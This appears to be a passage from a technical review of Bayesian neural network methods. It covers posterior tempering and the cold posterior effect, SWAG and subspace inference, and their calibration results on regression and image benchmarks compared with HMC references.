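The prior's scale comes from how far SGD moved on the same training data, so it depends on the learning rate, shuffling and the length of the collection window. As the temperature T grows, the posterior approaches a Gaussian around the SWA solution with the shape of SWAG's low-rank covariance, truncated to K directions. A high temperature therefore reduces the main advantage of subspace inference over SWAG, which is that the likelihood can correct the spread of the iterates.

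At T = 5,000, the tempered posterior in the 164-layer network was still narrower than SWAG's Gaussian along the leading direction, so the data were still constraining that coordinate. But the argument that any broad prior is adequate is weaker at this temperature, because it relies on the likelihood to set the posterior's width.

The posterior mean also moves. With λ = 0.1, σ = 1 and T = 5,000, it lies halfway between the peak of the likelihood and the prior's center. This is probably harmless here, since the prior is centered on the SWA network, which already predicts well.

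### The opposite result in the full weight space

A year later, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) sampled all the weights and found that they needed temperatures far below 1. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, they trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10. Predictions at T = 1 were worse than those of a single network trained with SGD. They improved significantly below T = 0.1, and at T = 0.0001 they were better than the single network's. Low temperatures also improved ECE and the Brier score. For a text classifier trained on film reviews, the best range was roughly 0.01 to 0.2. The paper calls the improvement at temperatures below 1 the cold posterior effect.

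Their T is slightly different because it divides the whole log-posterior, including the prior. Setting T = 1/5 is like training on five copies of the data with the prior also raised to the fifth power. If the posterior is Gaussian, tempering all of it multiplies the covariance by T and leaves the mean unchanged. Tempering only the likelihood moves the mean and can't make the posterior wider than the prior. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) generally recommends tempering only the likelihood, but recommends tempering the whole posterior when the aim is to match the exact posterior's predictions.

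The cause of the cold posterior effect is still in dispute. Wenzel and colleagues checked their sampler against HMC on synthetic data drawn from the model's own prior. T = 1 was best there, so they looked for the cause in the prior and the likelihood rather than the sampler. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found with HMC that the effect disappeared when they turned off data augmentation. At T = 1 their text classifier did better than an ensemble of 50 networks. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) complicates the augmentation explanation, because in its experiments augmentation, the prior, or curation (the careful selection of examples with clear labels) could each produce the effect alone. According to *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), later work found models in which the effect remains without augmentation. The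 effect also appears outside classification. In *Priors Matter* (2025), agents that learned simple games with Bayesian Q-learning did better at lower temperatures.

The best temperature is 0.0001 for a model with a posterior over all the weights and 5,000 for a model with only five coordinates. The full posterior includes a vast number of directions that the data hardly constrain, and it is about as wide as the prior in them, so networks drawn from it can disagree too much. Networks drawn from the five-coordinate posterior show almost no disagreement before the temperature is changed. Cooling the full posterior and warming the smaller one both move the predictions toward a moderate amount of disagreement, so we can't tell from either temperature alone whether Bayesian inference suits neural networks.

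### A temperature equal to the size of the dataset

Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, proposed fixing the temperature in advance. Networks normally train on the loss averaged over the data, while Bayes' rule uses the sum. They put the average into the posterior, which is equivalent to setting T = N, where N is the number of data points. They justify this with generalized Bayesian inference, which replaces the likelihood with a loss function and lets the loss have any weight relative to the prior.

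They build the subspace from the directions in which the loss curves most around the trained weights, rather than from SGD iterates. They find these directions by repeatedly multiplying vectors by an approximate Hessian, which they never store. The Laplace posterior has a simple formula in these directions, so they need no sampler for z. They also set the prior variance from the data, by maximizing an approximation to the probability of the data within the subspace.

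The number of directions started at one and increased until the intervals contained the desired share of held-out calibration points, up to a maximum of 50 in most of the tests. There were two versions of the interval. The sampled version draws weights and runs the real network 1,000 times to get a 90% interval. The linearized version replaces the network with its first-order expansion and uses the prediction plus or minus two standard deviations, a nominal 95% interval.

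The first problem was to fit a wavy one-dimensional function with known noise, using a network of 2,701 weights. The second was to predict the strengths of concrete mixtures in a standard dataset of 1,030, using a network of about a million weights.

| Problem | Intervals | Averaged loss (T = N) | Standard loss (T = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavy function, N = 50 | Sampled | 2 directions reach 90% | 31 directions reach 90% |
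| Wavy function, N = 1,000 | Sampled | 2 directions reach 90% | 43 directions reach 90% |
| Wavy function, N = 100 | Linearized | – | About 75% at 50 directions |
| Wavy function, N = 1,000 | Linearized | – | About 40% at 50 directions |
| Concrete | Sampled | 3 directions reach 90% | About 60% at 50 directions |
| Concrete | Linearized | 4 directions reach the target | Levels off below the target |

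With standard scaling and N = 1,000, reaching the target with the 43 directions left a mean that no longer followed the function well and intervals that were wide and erratic. Edeling and Coveney explain that the strongly curved directions contribute almost no variance at T = 1, so the procedure has to add weakly curved ones with a large variance. Moving far along these directions takes the network out of the region where the Gaussian approximation holds. Linearizing fixed the mean but left the intervals too narrow.

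Much of this probably comes from checking the intervals against noisy measurements. The linearized intervals contain only epistemic variance, with no term for observation noise. The same seems to be true of the sampled intervals, which Edeling and Coveney describe as coming from the network's outputs alone. An epistemic interval describes uncertainty about the underlying function, so a correct one should miss most noisy measurements when there are plenty of data.

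By the earlier arithmetic, each direction adds at most v/N to the average variance at T = 1, so 50 directions add at most 0.5v at N = 100 and 0.05v at N = 1,000. If those epistemic variances were exactly right, intervals of two standard deviations would contain about 75% and 34% of new noisy points, close to the reported 75% and 40%. Adding the known noise variance to the intervals would bring coverage to about 95% in both cases.

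At T = N each direction can add as much as v, one unit of noise variance, however large the dataset is. A few directions will then always be enough, which fits the results of two, three and four. The experiments show that weight uncertainty can be inflated until it covers the noise, but they are much weaker evidence that the standard posterior is too narrow about the function itself.

Edeling and Coveney also tried both scalings on a model with 1.6 million weights that generates molecules as strings of characters. Of 10,000 strings from the original network, 8,692 were valid molecules. With standard scaling and one to three directions, the number stayed between 8,709 and 8,753. With the averaged loss (T = N), it fell to 6,863 with one direction, 5,279 with two and 4,435 with three. The model was already reasonably well calibrated, so they had not expected calibration to improve and treat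 the test as a sensitivity study, but it does show that T = N can be far too high.

### Correction, calibration or symptom

On one view, tempering is a principled correction, because the standard posterior is optimal only if the model is right, and neural networks don't literally describe how labels arise. Generalized Bayesian inference permits a different weight on the data, and Edeling and Coveney's choice, the averaged loss, has the advantage of being the loss used in training. They find it more useful in a small subspace, though they don't consider standard scaling defective in itself, since a posterior should shrink as data accumulate.

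The difficulty is that at T = N the posterior no longer shrinks. Fifty examples and 50 million give the same width if the average loss has the same shape. More data should reduce epistemic uncertainty, so whatever this posterior measures, it isn't quite that. *Humble your Overconfident Networks* (2025) also sets T to the size of the training set, for a method that moves a population of networks toward the posterior. Without tempering, a single network ended up with nearly all the weight. The paper acknowledges that the method then no longer targets the true posterior. (It calls the result a cold posterior, although flattening the likelihood is the reverse of what Wenzel and colleagues did.)

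Izmailov and colleagues treat T as a setting to tune on held-out data, which makes tuning it a calibration step. On this view T needs no deeper justification, but it should be compared with other calibration methods, including temperature scaling, which also fits a single number to held-out data. A good NLL after tuning is then not evidence that the posterior had the right width.

Tuning the temperature T can make it extremely large for reasons unrelated to uncertainty about parameters. In a small experiment in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) simulated a linear regression with three inputs and fitted a model that left one out. When they chose T by Bayesian cross-validation, it grew roughly in proportion to N. The fitted model had only two coefficients, so this growth does not require a deep network.

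The missing input explains this growth. It adds 1 to the variance of the labels, so the effective noise variance is 2, but the fitted model assumes it is 1. The model can widen its predictions only by spreading out the coefficients. With a standard normal prior and standard normal inputs, two coefficients contribute an average variance of about 2/(N/T + 1), which equals the missing 1 when T = N. This rough calculation ignores the shift in the posterior mean, but it gives the observed growth.

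Ray and colleagues also proved that the usual guarantees weaken as T grows. Once T is of order √N or larger, the posterior mean is no longer equivalent to the maximum-likelihood estimate in large samples. When T is of order N, the posterior need not approach a normal distribution. For 50,000 images, √N is about 224, so T = 5,000 is well into the range where the prior still has influence. The theorems concern growing datasets and regular models, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

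McLatchie and colleagues add that if the model is wrong, tempering can't fix its calibration while the posterior stays concentrated, because the best single setting of the parameters is itself miscalibrated. They cite an earlier proposal to temper the predictive distribution as well as the posterior. In a classifier, this would mean using both T and the τ of temperature scaling.

Ng, van der Heide and colleagues (2024) observe in *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* that deep-learning researchers mainly want good predictions, while the generalized Bayes community wants a posterior that is useful when the model is wrong, and that these aims favor different temperatures. For prediction, they propose estimating the temperature T from the data as if it were a model parameter, which avoids a grid search.

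The third view is that needing a high T is a sign of a badly chosen subspace. Faller and Martin report that they needed no ad hoc tempering when they chose directions to preserve the predictive covariance. The variance inequality gives this view some support, because the missing variance depends on P, and a good P can recover most of it. Raising the temperature only increases the variance along directions already in the subspace, so predictions that depend on missing directions stay too certain while others may become too uncertain.

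But a better subspace can at best recover the full posterior's variance. In the regression case, with five coordinates at T = 1, the variance averaged over the training inputs can't exceed 5v/N, whichever five one picks. A good subspace of that size could still have substantial variance far from the data, but near the data it will behave like a single network. Very small subspaces therefore need tempering if the sampled networks are to disagree visibly on ordinary inputs. The evidence best supports describing the temperatures Izmailov and colleagues used as calibration on held-out data.

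### Choosing the number of directions

Izmailov and colleagues set the subspace dimension K by hand, to two, five or ten. For future work, they suggested choosing it automatically with Bayesian PCA, which estimates the number of real components in a dataset. That choice would depend on structure in the snapshots, which may have little to do with predictions. With 20 snapshots, even a random walk has 90% of its variance in five directions, so a rule based on explained variance would often give a K of about five regardless of the network.

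The coverage rule of Edeling and Coveney instead uses predictions, selecting the smallest K whose intervals contain enough calibration points. Besides the problem with noise, the selected K depends heavily on T, as the jump from 2 to 43 directions shows. The rule also needs many labeled examples. The concrete test had about 103 calibration points, which gives a standard error of three percentage points on a coverage of 90%, so the difference between three and four directions may be chance.

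Faller and Martin's criterion, which needs no labels, is the sum of the epistemic variances of the predictions, or the trace of Σ_P. The subspace with the larger sum is better. The inequality justifies this, since the sum can never exceed that of the full Laplace approximation. For a fixed K they also derived the best subspace, P = ΨJᵀU, where U holds the K leading eigenvectors of JΨJᵀ. The variance left out is the sum of the remaining eigenvalues, so one could in principle raise K until the subspace covers, say, 95% of the full approximation's total. For large networks that total is unknown. The trace can still rank subspaces of equal size, but it can't determine K, because it never decreases as directions are added.

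More variance also doesn't always improve calibration. The table gives the ECE that Faller and Martin measured with a practical version of their subspace, which estimates the curvature layer by layer. ImageNet10 is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Trained network alone | Smallest K tested | Largest K tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.041 | 0.010 (K = 120) | 0.016 (K = 1,000) |
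| CIFAR-10 | 0.038 | 0.029 (K = 120) | 0.025 (K = 1,000) |
| ImageNet10 | 0.040 | 0.036 (K = 10) | 0.048 (K = 100) |

Only CIFAR-10 benefited from more directions. On ImageNet10 the ECE was lowest at 10 and 20 directions, then rose steadily until it was worse than with no Bayesian treatment, though the standard error at K = 100 was 0.006. This is probably because each added direction lowers the network's confidence a little, which improves calibration only until the network is no longer overconfident.

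The effects of K and T partly overlap. If KT/N sets the average amount of disagreement among the sampled networks, ten directions at T = 2,500 give about as much as five at T = 5,000, and held-out NLL may be nearly the same for both. The settings differ in which inputs the networks disagree about. It would therefore make sense to choose K by retuning T for each value and comparing predictions on inputs unlike the training data, where five and ten directions are more likely to give different results.

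## Benchmark tests on regression and image data

Two papers from 2019 reported the first tests of SWAG and subspace inference on held-out data. The papers share five authors and several baseline runs, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be. They used networks that were standard at the time but are small now.

### How the regression tests worked

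Izmailov and colleagues used eleven regression datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection often used for comparisons. The smallest covers 308 yacht hulls and the largest has 63,608 records of metabolic networks. They used a network with one hidden layer of 50 units for five datasets, and deeper networks with layers of up to 1,000 units for the other six. Every network predicts a variance as well as a mean, so even a single network trained with SGD gives prediction intervals. The deeper networks also learned one noise variance shared by all inputs, because without it they were usually more overconfident.

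Each trial used a random 90% of the data for training and the rest for testing. The appendix gives 20 trials for the first group of datasets and 10 for the second, although the main text gives 20 for both. Izmailov and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay by hand.

The table gives the percentage of test outcomes that fell inside nominal 95% intervals.

| Dataset | SGD | Subspace, slice sampling | Subspace, variational | SWAG |
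|---|---|---|---|---|
| boston | 98.6 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| concrete | 86.4 | 94.1 | 93.4 | 93.3 |
| energy | 94.7 | 95.3 | 94.9 | 95.1 |
| naval | 94.8 | 97.8 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| yacht | 89.5 | 94.8 | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| elevators | 85.7 | 94.4 | 96.5 | 89.2 |
| keggD | 96.4 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 96.8 |
| keggU | 94.3 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 96.5 |
| protein | 92.7 | 96.5 | 95.9 | 96.0 |
| pol | 88.5 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 97.1 |
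| skillcraft | 97.9 | 97.9 | 97.8 | 97.8 |

On average, coverage differed from 95% by 3.8 percentage points with SGD, 2.5 with SWAG, 2.1 with variational inference in the subspace and 1.7 with slice sampling. The large improvements were all on datasets where SGD's intervals were too narrow. Averaging over networks adds variance to the predictions, so it can do little to correct intervals that are already too wide, as on boston. On naval, SGD's coverage was almost exactly 95%, and slice sampling made the intervals too wide. On pol, SGD's intervals were much too narrow, and slice sampling made them somewhat too wide.

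### Where the regression gains come from

On the concrete dataset, the typical prediction error was the same for SGD and slice sampling (5.19), so the better coverage must come from wider intervals. If the errors were Gaussian, raising coverage from 86.4% to 94.1% would take intervals about 27% wider. Multiplying the SGD network's predicted standard deviation by 1.27 would have the same effect, and that factor could be chosen on the validation splits used to tune T. Izmailov and colleagues did not include this baseline, so the concrete result doesn't show that subspace inference adds uncertainty where predictions are less accurate.

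On elevators, the typical error also fell, from 0.103 to 0.089. Some of that gain may come from averaging the weights rather than from inference around the average. The regression tables have no column for the SWA network alone, which would have separated the two effects.

Yacht is the only dataset where the inference method largely determined whether coverage improved. Slice sampling raised coverage from 89.5% to 94.8%, while variational inference raised it only to 89.8%. But each yacht test set has only 31 boats, so one boat changes coverage by about three points, and the standard deviation between splits was four to seven points.

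On the pol dataset, slice sampling covered 97.9% of outcomes, but its average log-likelihood was −0.19, with a standard deviation of 2.78 between splits. SGD scored 1.07 and variational inference 1.76, where higher is better. Coverage counts the outcomes that fall outside the intervals but ignores how far outside they are, so a few extreme misses can greatly lower the likelihood while hardly changing coverage. One very bad run in ten would be enough to produce the standard deviation of 2.78.

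Differences in ordinary training can be as large as the effect being tested, so the choice of baseline also matters. In the SWAG paper, Maddox and colleagues used the same kind of small network on some of the same datasets. On concrete, their conventionally trained network had a coverage of 90.9% and a log-likelihood of −3.02, compared with 86.4% and −3.18 for the baseline in the subspace paper. They trained it with Adam, a variant of SGD, because plain SGD had trouble converging. Measured against their network, slice sampling improves coverage by about three points instead of eight, and its log-likelihood of −3.01 is almost the same. On boston, the coverage of the two papers' baselines differs by more than seven points, 91.3% against 98.6%.

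Some full-weight methods also had better likelihoods on some datasets. Deterministic variational inference, which fits a Gaussian over all the weights without sampling, scored −1.01 on energy and −2.41 on boston, compared with −1.56 and −2.72 for slice sampling. Slice sampling scored higher on naval, concrete and yacht.

### Image classifiers

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both papers used the same three convolutional networks: VGG-16, a 164-layer residual network, and a WideResNet, which has fewer but much wider layers. Both collected snapshots on the schedule described earlier. SWAG averaged 30 sampled networks, and subspace inference used five directions at a temperature of 5,000. All methods started from SWA. The next table gives test NLL, averaged over three runs in most cases.

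| Dataset and network | SWA | SWA with temperature scaling | SWAG | Subspace, slice sampling | Subspace, variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.262 | 0.248 | 0.202 | 0.207 | 0.205 |
| CIFAR-10, 164-layer | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.123 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.108 | 0.106 | 0.112 | 0.109 | 0.108 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 1.278 | 1.039 | 0.948 | 1.015 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-100, 164-layer | 0.737 | 0.677 | 0.660 or 0.708 | 0.686 | 0.664 |
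| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.668 | 0.613 | 0.608 | 0.610 | 0.605 |

SWAG has two values for the 164-layer network on CIFAR-100 because its own paper reports 0.660 and the later one reports 0.708, with identical accuracy. The slice-sampling figure in that row is also doubtful. Elsewhere in the later paper, Izmailov and colleagues give 0.665 for SGD directions and 0.686 for random ones, so the main table may contain the wrong number.

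Subspace inference had a lower NLL than SWA in five of the six cases, but it rarely improved on SWAG. SWAG was better on VGG-16 with both datasets and on the 164-layer network with CIFAR-10. Using the figure reported in the SWAG paper, SWAG was also slightly better on the 164-layer network with CIFAR-100. On images, the simple Gaussian fitted by variational inference always did at least as well as slice sampling, which takes more computation.

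Simpler methods sometimes did better. For the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling had the lowest NLL, and plain SWA was ahead of both SWAG and subspace inference, although the differences were small. On VGG-16, averaging the predictions of the raw snapshots beat SWAG on both datasets, with an NLL of 0.188 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on CIFAR-100. On the two larger networks, it did worse than SWAG.

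Accuracy was within about half a percentage point of SWA's, so it explains little of the improvement in NLL. On CIFAR-100, most of the improvement seems to come from correcting the overall level of confidence. Temperature scaling adjusts only that level, and it achieved between 82% and 87% of the reduction in NLL that variational inference achieved over SWA. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, it achieved only a quarter of the reduction, which suggests that averaging predictions helped there in a way that adjusting a single temperature couldn't. However, the results of temperature scaling also varied a lot between runs in that case.

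The tables report NLL and accuracy but not ECE, so the calibration of subspace inference on images remains largely unmeasured. Izmailov and colleagues tuned T on validation data for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, so the other five rows are a fairer test. The tables also omit deep ensembles and HMC, so they don't show how the method compares with its strongest practical competitor or how close it is to the full posterior.

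### SWAG's calibration on familiar and unfamiliar images

Maddox and colleagues reported ECE for SWAG. They also tested SWAG on ImageNet and STL-10. STL-10 has nearly the same classes as CIFAR-10, but its photographs come from a different source, and they tested the networks trained on CIFAR-10 on it without retraining.

| Test data and network | SGD | SWA with temperature scaling | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
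| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.048 | 0.037 | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-10, 164-layer | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 0.187 | 0.029 | 0.040 |
| CIFAR-100, 164-layer | 0.101 | 0.018 | 0.059 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.048 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 0.055 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.048 | 0.018 | 0.028 |
| STL-10, VGG-16 | 0.215 | 0.209 | 0.146 |
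| STL-10, 164-layer | 0.176 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| STL-10, WideResNet | 0.156 | 0.137 | 0.102 |

SWAG was better calibrated than ordinary training in every comparison. On CIFAR and ImageNet, it was better calibrated than temperature scaling in three of eight comparisons and worse in five, though only slightly worse in two of those. Maddox and colleagues cite temperature scaling's need for a validation set as an advantage for SWAG, but this advantage is limited because they also recommend choosing SWAG's learning rate on validation data.

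The methods sometimes ranked differently by ECE than by NLL. For the 164-layer network on CIFAR-100, a Laplace approximation had a lower ECE than SWAG (0.016 against 0.059) but a higher NLL (0.788 against 0.660). The subspace paper reports only NLL on images, so its methods might also rank differently by ECE.

The STL-10 results are the best evidence that SWAG does more than rescale confidence. A scaling factor chosen on CIFAR-10 images barely helped on STL-10, while SWAG cut the calibration error by about a third, though the networks were still badly overconfident. Part of the remaining error is unavoidable because one of the ten STL-10 classes, monkeys, isn't in CIFAR-10, so every prediction on those images is wrong.

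Maddox and colleagues also trained a WideResNet on five CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. A good method should be much less certain about the five classes it has never seen. They measured the distance between the distributions of predictive entropy for seen and unseen classes, where a larger distance means the network separates the two more clearly. SWAG scored 3.31 and the ordinary SGD network 3.14, a small gain on a single architecture. SWA alone scored 1.68, so most of the improvement from sampling around the average recovered what averaging the weights had lost.

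### Later tests by other groups

Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough independent test of SWAG in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*. They trained 30 networks from different random starts for each of five combinations of dataset and architecture, then ran SWAG from every one. Besides CIFAR, they used SST-2, a set of film review sentences labeled by sentiment, and QM9, where the network predicts an energy for each molecule. Their image networks were WideResNets with 16 or 28 layers. They avoided batch normalization, so they didn't need to recompute its averages for each draw.

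Including SWA in the comparison separates the effect of averaging weights from the effect of sampling around the average. The comparison also includes Monte Carlo dropout, which averages predictions made with random units switched off.

| Dataset and network | NLL, single network | NLL, SWAG | ECE, single network | ECE, SWA | ECE, SWAG | ECE, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 16 layers | 0.222 | 0.180 | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
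| CIFAR-10, 28 layers | 0.215 | 0.146 | 0.033 | 0.030 | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100, 16 layers | 1.022 | 0.960 | 0.066 | 0.058 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| SST-2, small BERT | 0.412 | 0.401 | 0.033 | 0.089 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| QM9, graph network | −3.091 | −3.152 | 0.051 | 0.041 | 0.049 | 0.045 |

(The NLL for QM9 is negative because the network predicts a probability density, which can exceed 1.)

The gains on image data clearly replicate. ECE fell by at least 70% in all three cases, with standard errors of 0.001 or less. SWA alone barely changed ECE, so almost all of the improvement in calibration comes from sampling. This evidence is stronger than that in the 2019 papers, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of sampling from that of the learning rate, because Jordahn and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for SWA and SWAG.

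On the other two datasets, the change in ECE was within the margin of error. SWA was much worse than the original network on SST-2, probably because a language model trained from scratch on so little text overfits when training continues. SWAG reversed this decline but improved little on the original network. On QM9, SWA had better NLL and ECE than SWAG, so sampling around the average made the predictions slightly worse.

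Dropout performed about as well as SWAG overall, with lower ECE on three of the five problems and better NLL on CIFAR-100 and QM9. The comparison omitted temperature scaling, which is a significant gap given how well that method performed in 2019.

Jordahn and colleagues also tuned SWAG's learning rate for each image network, trying 21 values and keeping the one with the best validation likelihood. At 100 epochs per value, the search took up to 2,100 epochs for the 16-layer networks, while training the original network took at most 100. They point out that such tuning is itself a form of calibration. With a default learning rate, SWAG may perform worse than in their results.

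Results were less consistent in an earlier replication, *On the Validity of Bayesian Neural Networks for Uncertainty Estimation* (Mitros and Mac Namee, 2019), which tested the three architectures from the SWAG paper on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). SWAG improved ECE in eight of nine cases. The exception was the 164-layer network on CIFAR-10, where ECE rose from 0.031 to 0.049, although Maddox and colleagues had seen a large improvement in the same setting. Mitros and Mac Namee give no error bars, so the increase could be variation between runs.

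On unseen classes, SWAG beat the ordinary network in only four of the nine cases. It helped all three WideResNets, the architecture Maddox and colleagues had used for this test. But on CIFAR-10 the score for the 164-layer network fell from 4.24 to 1.81, and VGG-16 also did worse. A plausible reason, given in the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), is that SWAG calibrates well on familiar data but explores only one region of good solutions, which limits its ability to detect unfamiliar inputs.

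Papers that report results for SWAG don't always use the full method. Mitros and Mac Namee describe a purely diagonal covariance. *Assessments of epistemic uncertainty using Gaussian stochastic weight averaging for fluid-flow regression* (Morimoto, Fukami and colleagues, 2021) also describes one, and even the part it labels low-rank is a separate variance for each weight. In the original tests, the diagonal version was usually less well calibrated than the full one, so a poor result from a simplified version is weaker evidence against the full method.

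*Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks for Geophysical Applications* (Mosser and Zabihi Naeini, 2021) found no gain from SWAG in networks that mark geological faults in three-dimensional seismic images. On 400 synthetic test images, a single network trained in the usual way had an expected calibration error of 0.0092, compared with 0.0097 for SWAG. SWAG was also slightly worse on negative log-likelihood and the Brier score. Adding noise to the test images worsened every score but didn't change the order. The single network was already well calibrated, perhaps because its training images were generated continuously and never repeated, so SWAG's extra spread had little overconfidence to correct and was likely to make the scores worse.

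There is less evidence from 2026, and it is somewhat less favorable. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), which proposes a rival low-rank method, tested SWAG with several random seeds on SST-2, hospital records and Beijing air-quality data. SWAG was competitive on some measures of calibration, but deep ensembles did better on the main predictive scores.

On very small datasets, SWAG may collect too few snapshots to give valid output. This happened in some runs in *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026), which repeated regression tests at many training-set sizes. The failures occurred with up to 200 training examples on a dataset of bicycle rentals in Seoul, and at every size on one of the six datasets. The other methods, including dropout and deep ensembles, always gave valid results. The main analysis leaves SWAG out because of these failures.

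Nearly all of this later work tests SWAG, and independent tests of subspace inference with directions from SGD iterates are much harder to find. The closest recent test on UCI data is *Compressed Active Subspaces for Scalable Bayesian Inference* (2026), which samples 16 coordinates in networks of about 7,000 to 15,000 weights. It uses active subspaces, the directions that most affect the network's output, and finds them in a compressed version of the weight space. Coverage of the 95% intervals was generally close to 95%, with or without the compression. Sampling a few coordinates can therefore give good intervals on these small problems without directions from SGD.

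## Tests against a reference posterior

SWAG and subspace inference can score well on held-out data even if they approximate the posterior poorly. Testing the approximation requires a reference that covers all the weights, such as HMC draws or a Laplace approximation. Few studies have made this comparison, and most of them used small networks. The most relevant ones test SWAG, subspaces built in other ways, or subsets of individual weights, so the evidence on subspaces built from SGD iterates is indirect.

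### What agreement with a reference proves

An approximation that agrees with a converged HMC run is faithful to the posterior for that network, prior and dataset. Agreement with a full Laplace approximation shows only that little was lost by leaving out most directions. That approximation is itself a Gaussian around one trained network and may be far from the posterior.

The result of a test also depends on whether it compares weights or predictions. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's function, so a layer of 50 units has 50! equivalent orderings. Two correct samplers can end up in different orderings and look far apart in weight space while making the same predictions.

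Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues compared the chains from their large HMC runs using R̂, a diagnostic that is close to 1 when each chain varies as much as all of them pooled. R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on a set of film reviews, though it was very large for some weights. The chains had therefore converged well enough to serve as a reference for most predictions but not for weights. Sommer and Rügamer caution that even agreement between predictions can mislead, and that nobody can guarantee convergence in a large network.

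### What HMC at full scale showed

The 70,248 steps per draw in those runs were meant to cover a quarter of the HMC particle's period of oscillation. On a round Gaussian with standard deviation α, the period is 2πα. After a quarter of it, the particle's position depends only on the random push it received, so the new draw is independent of the old one. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues used the prior's α because they argued that in large networks the prior mostly determines the posterior's scale. With a prior variance of 1/5, the path length is π√(1/5)/2 ≈ 0.70248, which takes 70,248 steps of 0.00001.

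If the prior sets the scale in most directions, a Gaussian that extends only as far as SGD moved will be much too narrow in weight space. Its shape will also be wrong. In a two-dimensional slice through three draws from one HMC chain, each draw appeared to lie in a separate peak, although the chain must have moved between the peaks outside the slice.

The same paper has the only direct comparison of HMC with subspace inference from SGD iterates, on five small UCI regression datasets using a network with a hidden layer of 50 units. HMC at T = 1 generally matched or beat subspace inference and SWAG on both prediction error and likelihood, often by a wide margin. On boston, HMC had slightly higher error but much better likelihood. The predictions of subspace inference and SWAG therefore differed noticeably from HMC's, though part of the difference may come from the priors, since subspace inference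 puts its prior on the coordinates z. The paper compares test scores rather than the predictive distributions themselves.

Being close to HMC is not always desirable. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, HMC was the worst of the methods tested. At high levels of corruption, a single SGD network did better. Lowering the temperature improved HMC's results considerably, so the standard posterior for this model and prior seems to give poor predictions on such images.

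### SWAG scored well and covered badly

The most detailed comparison of SWAG with HMC is by Staber and Da Veiga (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks*. They used four artificial regression problems with known true functions and generated 500 training sets for each. The networks had between 2,651 and 20,501 weights. For the HMC reference, they ran three chains of 200 draws, with 10,000 steps per draw, and discarded the first 100 draws of each chain. They ran 13 other algorithms, most of them with ten different step sizes.

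Repeating the training 500 times makes the coverage figures unusually reliable. With a single training set, coverage varied so much that a method could appear to reach 95% by luck even if its average was far lower. The table gives each method's coverage at the setting that came closest to 95%. The comparison method is a version of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to SGD to sample approximately from the posterior.

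| Problem | SWAG | SGLD with reduced gradient noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1: test inputs like the training inputs | 20% | 97% |
| 2: gap in the training inputs | 27% | 95% |
| 3: only two training points in the gap | 75% | 92% |
| 4: several gaps, and inputs beyond the data | 54% | 53% |

SWAG's predictions explained at least 99% of the variance on the first two problems. On the first, the label noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, which would limit any method to about 96% if the test targets were noisy, so the targets seem to have been the noise-free function. If so, the intervals needed to cover only epistemic uncertainty, and SWAG's were much too narrow. Its intervals were better on the third problem, but its predictions there were poor.

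The learning rate may explain part of this. The rates for SWAG ran from 0.0000001 to 0.00001, compared with 0.01 in the VGG-16 runs. If the loss was a sum over about a hundred examples instead of an average, the highest rate would be equivalent to about 0.001, still only about a tenth of the VGG-16 rate. SWAG's variance grows with the learning rate, so higher rates might have widened the intervals. But Staber and Da Veiga chose the ranges separately for each type of algorithm, and on the third problem at least one SWAG setting gave no valid accuracy score, possibly because training diverged.

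Despite its poor coverage, SWAG had some of the lowest values of the kernel Stein discrepancy, a measure of distance from the posterior that needs no reference draws. The discrepancy averages a function of the log-posterior's gradients at pairs of draws. Staber and Da Veiga point out that it is insensitive to how probability is divided among separate peaks.

A simple calculation suggests another reason. Suppose the posterior is a standard normal in d = 10,401 dimensions, the size of the network in the first problem. Let the kernel's length scale ℓ be the typical distance between draws, so that ℓ² = 2d. If 2,000 draws all sit exactly at the peak, every gradient is zero and the squared discrepancy is d/ℓ² = 0.5. With 2,000 perfect draws from the posterior, the usual estimate also pairs each draw with itself, which contributes

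$$\frac{d + d/\ell^2}{2000} \approx 5.2$$

The perfect draws therefore score ten times worse than copies of a single point. This would favor narrow approximations such as SWAG's. It also fits the result for a Laplace approximation with layer-by-layer curvature, which had the worst discrepancies (100,000 to 10 million) but covered 99% of the targets.

For the comparison with HMC, Staber and Da Veiga used the maximum mean discrepancy. With their choice of kernel, and with w and w′ drawn from the approximation and v and v′ from HMC, it is

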